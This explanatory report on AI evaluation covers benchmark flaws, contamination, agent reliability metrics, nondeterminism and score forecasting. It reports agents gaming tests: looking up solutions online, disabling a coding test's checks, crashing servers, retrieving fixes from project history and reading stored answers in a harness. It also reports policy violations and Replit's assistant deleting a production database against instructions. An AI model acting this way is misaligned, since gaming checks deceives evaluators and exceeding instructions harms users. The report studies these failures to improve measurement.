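Auditors can't read every question in every benchmark, but they can use models' answers to choose which questions to check. On a good question, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than models that do badly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used 66 models' answers to 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, to calculate the correlation between success on each question and the score on the rest of the test. The correlation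 was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for others, which some models with high scores on the rest of the test got wrong and weaker models got right.

A low correlation may come from a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording, or a skill that few other questions test. A person still has to read the question to find out which.

The same kind of data can show that a test measures the wrong thing. In one bAbI task, the model reads rules such as "Sheep are afraid of mice" and works out what a particular animal fears. The paper's analysis grouped the questions by which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If deduction alone decided the results, the animal in the answer should make no difference. Some models may prefer "wolf" because a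 wolf is a plausible thing to fear.

### Contamination and looking up the answer

Contamination can let a model recall a benchmark's answers from its training data instead of solving the problems. The SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on large amounts of public text and code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original human fix for some of the problems.

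Asking a model to recite a solution is one way to detect contamination. It can show that the model was trained on the solution, but not how much this raised its score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model may also have learned from a solution that it can't recite word for word.

Another method is to write new questions in the same style and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found significant drops, which they read as a likely sign of contamination. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, this method comes closer to measuring how much the score was inflated. Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter the benchmark's files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably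 included those files.

An agent with internet access can look up answers online during a test, which Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call solution contamination. In 2025 they used an AI tool to search the centre's past test transcripts and found agents that had downloaded newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, or looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity puzzles. Successful cheating of this kind appeared in at least 0.1% of the transcripts for SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% of those for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

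Those rates are tiny, but later tests found much higher ones. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an experiment that Cursor, a coding-tool company, ran on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max passed, it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

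The model's score fell by only 14 points, although retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of its original 87 points (63%). It apparently still passed about three quarters of the tasks it had previously passed with retrieved fixes, this time without looking anything up. It may have solved them or remembered the fixes from training, which sealing the history would not prevent. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

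Private questions, like those in NIST's new testing programme, make both problems less likely, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key. Testers also have to send the questions to the model's supplier if the supplier hosts the model. Newly written questions avoid old leaks, but only until someone publishes them or the answers spread.

### Scoring rules and the harness

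Evaluators also have to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheated. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. This includes looking up solutions and gaming the grader. Some agents disabled the checks in a coding test, and others crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the particular weakness the task specified. The crashes occurred in at least 4.8% of the transcripts on one of CAISI's internal benchmarks.

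Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, passes 20 by cheating, and fails 20. Its score is 80% if cheating counts as success and 60% if it counts as failure. If the evaluator discards the 20 runs where the agent cheated, the score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but an agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have done worse. A report that gives only one of the three figures should state which rule it used.

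The harness can change a score even when the model stays the same, as it did in the Cursor experiment, which restricted what the model could reach. Prompts can also affect scores. On ten benchmarks, Desai and colleagues' rankings mostly agreed with those of HELM, an earlier large comparison, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where software checked free-form answers against a key, the average was only 0.25. HELM included worked examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not, so the models in the two studies probably formatted their answers differently. But only three models appeared in both datasets, so a single swap in the order changes the correlation a lot. The comparison is a reason to check the answer format, but it can't establish how much prompts matter in general.

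Published scores often seem to conflict. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for sampling error, and two properly conducted runs of a 200-question test can differ by that much.

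Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test, such as the answer length limit and the temperature (how much chance affects the model's choice of words). At least one item was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where developers and outside evaluators both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

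### Proposed remedies

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide for developers, deployers and outside evaluators who run benchmarks. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. According to Smith's summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure, whether each benchmark measures it directly or only stands in for it, and how they will use the result. They should also keep settings comparable between models, think carefully before allowing internet access, report confidence intervals, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

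This advice would help with BBQ, whose label doesn't match what it measures. It would help less with broken tasks unless evaluators also inspected individual failures. The draft covers debugging, and the Princeton researchers want that section to include a warning that errors in the answer key can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network that works on AI measurement, published its own practices for automated tests. These practices don't cover the interpretation of results, and they refer evaluators to other documents, including AI 800-2, for the extra problems that agents raise.

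*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish each question, the exact input, the settings, the model's answer and its score. To show that this is practical, it introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Anyone could then search for questions with a suspicious pattern of answers, as in the MMLU analysis, without paying to run the models again.

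Publishing questions and answers may make contamination worse. According to the paper, developers can also use the release to filter known questions out of their training data, and evaluators can delay publication or give access only to verified researchers. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, so delays and restricted access seem the safer choice for a test that is still in use. NIST similarly suggests sharing solutions only on request, but it encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that others can look for cheating.

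Reuel and colleagues propose evaluation cards, which combine what is publicly known about a benchmark, a test run and a model in one record. A card flags missing settings and conflicting results, and shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score. The cards also reveal gaps in documentation. For the median benchmark, public sources supplied only 10.7% of the information that a card has fields for. However, a card doesn't show whether the information is correct, so SWE-bench Verified could have had a complete card even though it rejected working code.

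### What a repaired benchmark leaves open

Even a benchmark without any of these faults would not show how well a model will do in actual work. An audit that discredits a score doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than the score suggested, because overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting good code, and leaked solutions raise them by giving the model credit for work it did not do.

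What counts as a fault may also depend on the job. Copying a published fix ruins a test of problem-solving, but a programmer who finds a published fix should usually use it. Cursor's 87.1% may therefore be the more relevant score for a company whose bugs mostly have public fixes, while 73.0% is probably a better guide for one with private code and new bugs. Even 73.0% comes from other people's projects and a test with many broken tasks. As with the invoices, the company would have to test the model on its own bugs, with the access the model would have in use.

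## Experiments that run the same task many times

Most benchmark scores come from one attempt at each task, so they don't show whether a model would solve the same tasks again. Researchers can test this by giving the model each task several times under the same conditions and recording every result.

### Two agents with 60% accuracy

Suppose an airline is choosing between two AI customer-service agents, and both solve 60% of its test cases. The steady agent solves the same 60% every time and fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any given case each time it tries.

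Outcome consistency puts a number on this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as

$$C = \frac{(2s_1-1)^2 + (2s_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2s_T-1)^2}{T}$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task *t*. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

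Two other measures, pass@k and pass^k, count successes only. For a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and the agent's true success rate on task *t* is $p_t$, the averages over all tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

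| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can recognise a wrong result. A programmer with a good automated test could run the erratic agent up to five times on each task, keep the first version that passes, and get working code on 99% of tasks, while the steady agent would stay at 60%. But an airline that lets an agent issue refunds without review has only one attempt per customer, so pass@5 is irrelevant.

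The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, complains that every AI lab reports pass@k and almost none reports pass^k. According to the article, the best agents in the original 2024 τ-bench results solved fewer than half the tasks in a single run and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs (pass^8). An agent with a 50% chance on every task would pass all eight runs on only 0.4% of tasks. A result near a quarter would therefore mean that the agents succeeded fairly consistently on some tasks and almost always failed on others.

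### How many runs are enough?

Five successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that succeeds on a task only 55% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding five times in a row. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds on a given task at least 95% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure.

Using few runs also inflates the outcome consistency score. Over five runs the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average, because on many tasks it would give the same result four or five times by luck. If the true value is *C* and the runs are independent, the expected score over *K* runs is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*. An agent that flipped a coin on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, so a five-run score of 0.2 effectively means zero consistency.

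Repeated runs also make comparisons of ordinary accuracy more precise. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, reports in *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that it ran 711 tasks five times each. The agents had to look up records, follow a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5 at the same settings. Random variation between runs could give such a difference a standard error of up to 2.7 points with one run per task, but at most 1.2 points with five. This variation is therefore unlikely to explain even the smallest drop, although a different set of tasks might favour the newer model.

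In their comment on NIST's draft guide, researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of evaluations. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks, five runs

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers kept only the 26 airline tasks with no known grading errors.

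Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, simulated failures such as time-outs and error messages, and changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and later checked the transcripts for broken rules.

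Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. The table below compares three of the agents. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench figures from the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

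| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
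| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

### Consistency

GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was only 0.02 higher, at 0.60. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. To average 0.60, GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on between 42% and 62% of the tasks. The same calculation for τ-bench gives 18% to 27%.

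Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent than GPT-5.5 on GAIA because it failed most tasks every time. Outcome consistency depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. For the weakest models, low accuracy may explain part of the result.

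The preprint's outcome-consistency figures, which people still quote, are not comparable with the ones above. The original formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose five results did not all agree, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final version.

The paper also measured whether agents took similar paths each time. One score compares the mix of actions in two runs, such as searches and file reads, and another compares their order. All 15 agents scored higher on the mix than on the order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when" and treats as a sign of unstable planning. However, two runs with different mixes of actions must also differ as sequences, and under the paper's formulas the order score can never exceed the mix score, so only the size of the gap is informative.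 For GPT-5.5 on GAIA the gap was fairly large, with scores of 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order.

Costs also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half the average cost of a task. It scored 0.84 on τ-bench, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly a sixth of the average. Most agents' costs were less predictable on GAIA's harder questions, where the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions.

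### Paraphrases, faults and changed formats

A robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues cap the score at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under the changed conditions.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was fairly mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software then tried up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so a fault reached the agent on about 2% of calls. The agents also did well when data formats changed, but the researchers acknowledge that the changes they tested cover only part of what happens in practice. The tests did not include changes to an API version, for example.

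Agents handled paraphrases less well, especially on GAIA, where the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The researchers suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent only a few sensible actions, so a small misreading has a limited effect. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and base every later step on what it finds.

Some paraphrases changed more than the wording. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, which gives away two reasoning steps. A more heavily reworded τ-bench example turns "3 checked bags" into three bags in total, so an agent that checked fewer than three might have followed the new instruction correctly. These examples are illustrations, and the paper does not report how many paraphrases had such problems. An evaluator who repeats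 the test should have people check a sample of the paraphrases.

The experiment also changed one condition at a time, whereas several may change at once in real use, such as when a user writes a vague request while the booking system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes a score that depends on the number of runs, the amount of rewording and the rate of tool failures together. It counts two runs as equivalent if they leave the system in the same end state, even if the agent's messages differ. Its experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, but the method would also work with newer models.

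### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its average success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For example, GPT-5.5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.2 on GAIA but had slightly worse discrimination (0.76 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance).

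All these scores depend on asking the agent for a number after it has finished. The researchers chose this method because ordinary customers of the leading AI companies can use it but cannot examine a model's internal calculations.

GPT-4o checked the τ-bench transcripts for safety violations: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and customers who talked the agent out of a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 5.1% and Claude 3 Haiku in 64%. With 26 tasks, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 is too small to matter.

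The combined safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. GPT-5.5 scores 0.96, even though it broke a rule in one case out of sixteen. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious harm.

They also argue that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind several well-known failures before the products were released. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This argument relies on hindsight, since the researchers matched each failure to a suitable metric and did not test the products.

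### Does reliability come with capability?

The paper's main conclusion is that accuracy improved rapidly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. On the tracker, the newest models are much more accurate than their predecessors, but only a little more reliable on τ-bench and hardly more reliable on GAIA.

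Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. New benchmarks also get harder as models improve.

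The reply is correct, but the tracker also gives the objection some support. The four most accurate agents, which solved between 74.6% and 80.0% of tasks across the two benchmarks, hold the first four places for overall reliability. They also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. (Fifth place goes to Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate agent of all.)

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scales. Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% but an overall reliability of 0.69, because an agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency and robustness. The top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87. Between the two agents, accuracy rises by about 70% of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability by about 58%. Reliability still improves less, but the gap is smaller than a graph of the raw scores would suggest. The comparison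 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because neither model's accuracy is close enough to 0 or 100% to make consistency high automatically.

(GPT-5.5's overall reliability on GAIA did rise, from 0.72 to 0.79. Most of the increase came from robustness, since GPT-5.2 had done unusually badly when tools failed.)

Another objection is that users don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. The researchers answer that deployers can ignore the scores that don't fit their purpose, or give them less weight.

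The results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness. On τ-bench, one task is worth almost four percentage points. The team also closed three loopholes in its GAIA harness after finding that agents could read the correct answers in a stored file, recognise the benchmark from its file paths, or visit websites that published the answers. An agent that finds a leaked answer in one run but not in the next would appear more accurate and less consistent than it is.

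### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero, the software makes no random choices and always picks the next piece of text that the model scores highest. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever they could, but the results still varied.

Part of the reason is that computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions, which keep more digits but have the same problem.

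The order of the additions can change because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may divide up the additions differently for different sizes. The effect on the scores is tiny, but if two possible words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that word. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2025 work on this problem by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and also mention variation in how the hardware schedules its calculations.

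An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can remove this source of variation by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines are slower, because the fastest ones adapt to the batch. Customers of a hosted model usually can't make this change themselves.

Removing the variation also does not improve accuracy. The agent would give the same answer each time it received an identically worded request, but that answer could be wrong. Two customers who phrased the same request differently could still get different results.

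Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could not be set to temperature zero, so the researchers ran them at their suppliers' default settings. This may explain some of the difference in consistency between reasoning models and the other models. Deployers who choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy can expect more variation than the experiment found.

### Long conversations and long tasks

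Many tests give a model all the information it needs in the first message, but real users often reveal it bit by bit. The Working Prototype describes a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues, from Microsoft and Salesforce, that simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The success rate fell from about 90% with a complete request to about 65% when the same information arrived over several turns. A likely reason is that a model guesses at a missing detail early on and keeps using the guess after the user has supplied the real one. The models in the experiment are more than a year old, and newer ones may show a smaller drop. Deployers can check by running their own test cases in both forms.

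Long tasks create a similar problem even when the instructions are complete. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish about 90% of such tasks, it would need to either get 99.9% of the steps right or catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors.

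Real errors are rarely independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an engineer can't calculate how often both will succeed by multiplying their separate success rates. If two agents each succeed on 90% of cases, both will succeed on 81% if their failures are independent, but on 90% if they always fail on the same cases. Shared failures make the system less reliable, however, if the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. Both agents would then be wrong on 10% of cases if they always failed together, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

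Time horizons measure how performance declines as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

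An 80% horizon less than a third as long as the 50% horizon would suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Neither horizon directly measures how consistently a model performs when it repeats the same task. A model that succeeds on half of all ten-hour tasks might solve the same half every time, or it might have an even chance of solving each one.

### Voting, retries and narrower tools

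The obvious remedy for an erratic agent is to run it several times and take the most common answer. If each wrong answer counts as a vote against the right one, a majority vote over five runs would raise the erratic agent's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but it would not change the steady agent's accuracy. On a task that an agent solves only 40% of the time, a vote over three runs would lower the success rate to 35%. Voting also multiplies the cost, and the agent has to propose its action before carrying it out, because otherwise five runs could issue five refunds.

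Rabanser and colleagues list voting among the open questions because the classical mathematics of voting assumes independent errors, whereas language models often share training data and make the same mistakes. They did not test voting themselves.

Retries work well for failures that the software can detect, such as a lost connection. The Princeton harness retried these failed calls up to three times. But a wrong answer that looks normal triggers no retry, and retrying an action can do harm. If a refund went through but the confirmation was lost, a second attempt may pay the customer twice, so the payment system needs a way to recognise a repeated request.

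The main evidence for giving an agent fewer and more specific tools is the difference in results between the two benchmarks, which differ in their questions as well as their tools. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.83 on τ-bench, with its short list of airline tools, and 0.60 on GAIA, where the agent could browse the web and run code. It also ordered its actions much more consistently on τ-bench (0.82 against 0.53). A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks with a long and a short list of tools, and run each version many times.

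## Studies that try to predict where a model will fail

A firm that plans to use a model might want three predictions. It may want to know how well next year's model will score overall, so that it can budget. It may want to know whether today's model will read a particular invoice correctly before handing it over. And it may want a confidence score with each answer, so that a clerk can check the doubtful ones. A good forecast of the overall score doesn't provide the other two. If next year's model will read 90% of invoices correctly, the firm still has to find out which 10% it will misread.

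### Forecasting the score of a future model

Developers forecast scores with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of computation (compute) that went into training it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a law of this form:

$$-\ln P = E + \frac{K}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *P* is the pass rate on a benchmark and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the part of the error that no amount of compute would remove, and α is how fast the rest shrinks. Researchers estimate *E*, *K* and α from small models and extrapolate to a large one.

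Small errors in α change the prediction a lot. Suppose *E* is zero and a small model passes 10% of the tasks. For a model with 100 times the compute, the formula predicts a pass rate of 56% if α is 0.3 and 40% if α is 0.2.

The paper backtested its forecasts by hiding the result of the model that used the most compute, the open research model Pythia-12B, and predicting it from models that used less. The forecasts were useful as long as some of those models used at least about 1% of Pythia-12B's compute. When all of them used less than that, the errors grew and the parameter estimates became unreliable. The test covered only one model family on one benchmark, so the 1% figure is not a general rule.

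On a hard benchmark, every small model may score zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examines forecasting scores on such a benchmark by making it easier with hints and using the easier scores. Some kinds of hint add no information. For example, if testers replace half of each model's answers with correct ones, a model that scored 0% now scores 50%, and one that scored 10% scores 55%. The same formula converts the old score to the new one for every model, so two models that both scored zero still get the same score. The paper shows that no method of this kind can beat a forecast from the original scores alone, and mixing in correct answers gave terrible forecasts in its experiments.

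A forecast should also come with a margin of error. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated four underlying abilities from the scores of many open models and calculated a 95% prediction interval for each new score. Nearly all the intervals contained the model's actual score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) were wide. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPQA scores of commercial models with known compute, and a more flexible curve gave much the same result. This supports the choice of curve, but it is weaker evidence than a correct forecast because both curves were fitted to the same data.

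When nobody outside the company knows a model's compute, analysts can try to predict one benchmark from another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) did this for 34 models, mostly with scores that the developers had reported themselves:

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench Verified} + 46.4$$

The correlation was 0.72, and the 95% prediction interval was ±16.2 points. A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score 87% on GPQA, with an interval from 71% to 104%, the upper end of which exceeds the maximum possible score. The errors also varied by developer, with Google's models scoring 5.5 points higher than predicted on average and Anthropic's 6.9 points lower. The paper fixed the formula in March 2026 and then compared it with five models released in April. One of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 2.9 points higher than predicted. That is close, but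 a score could easily fall within an interval 32 points wide.

For the leading commercial models, the data needed for better forecasts are often missing. Costa examined records for 62 systems up to August 2026 and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. Revisions to the tests also complicate forecasts. Seven systems took both versions of METR's test, and Costa's fitted line implies that a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this would make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems. Costa estimates that about 31 systems would be needed to detect a 10% difference in slope reliably.

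To save money, evaluators also predict a model's full benchmark score from a few well-chosen questions. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of such methods by Zhang and colleagues. None of the methods consistently beat the plain average on a random set of questions when the new model was more accurate than the models used to develop the method. People usually most want to test new models, which are often stronger than the old ones.

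### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

Predictions about single answers need different measures. Suppose a model gives *N* answers, each with a stated confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

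$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

AUROC measures discrimination, as the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. It is the same measure as the AUC in the audit of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. A tie counts as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

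$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The invoice reader from the earlier example, which always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, has a calibration error of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The table compares this "flat" model with the overconfident one from the same example and a more informative one, each right on 80 of 100 invoices. The last column shows how many errors a clerk would find by checking the 20 invoices with the lowest confidence.

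| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 80% every time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 4 on average |
| Overconfident | 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.20 | 1 | 0.18 | 20 |
| Informative | 95% on 80 invoices (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 16 |

The overconfident model has the worst Brier score of the three, yet its ranking leads the clerk to every error. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a deployer who sees only that number can't tell which of them is the problem. (The ECE also depends on the grouping. If the evaluator puts everything from 90% to 100% in one group, the overconfident model's error is 0.18.)

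### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A benchmark average, like the flat model's confidence, is no use for predicting single answers because it assigns every question the same chance of success. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates each question by what it demands and each model by the demands it can meet. The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

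The work begins with written rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two are volume (how much work the question involves) and atypicality (how unusual it is, since a model may have memorised a common question). Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. A question with ten easy sums has more volume than a question with one, but needs no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, because multiple choice makes guessing easier.

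GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. People also rated a sample of the questions, and Zhou and colleagues report good agreement between the human ratings and GPT-4o's.

Next, 15 models answered the questions. For each kind of demand, the researchers plotted a model's success rate against the demand level and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other difficulties from distorting the curve, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than the one they were plotting. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. A model with an ability of 4 has an even chance of success at level 4, so a safe limit for unsupervised work would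 be well below that level.

Finally, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor was a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, and it estimated the chance that the model would answer a question correctly from the question's 19 ratings. They compared these predictors with random forests that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. Each cell in the table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

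| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
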